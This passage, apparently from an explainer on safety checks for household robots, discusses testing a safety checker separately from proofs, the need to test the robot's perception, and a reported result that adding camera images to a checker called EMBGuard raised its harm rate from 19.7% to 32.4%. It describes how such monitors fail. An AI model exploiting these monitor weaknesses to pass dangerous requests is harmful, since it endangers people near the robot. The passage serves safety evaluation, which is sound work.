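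Testing the check separately therefore answers part of the objection. It gives developers an error rate and shows them which mistakes to fix, but it doesn't restore the certainty of a proof. The tests also have to cover the robot's perception, because a correct rule about toddlers can't protect a toddler who is missing from the scene graph. Adding a camera image doesn't necessarily help. When Wang and colleagues gave EMBGuard the robot's view as well as the text of the request, the rate of harm rose from 19.7% to 32.4%. They suggest that the ordinary household objects filling most of the image made dangerous requests look safe.
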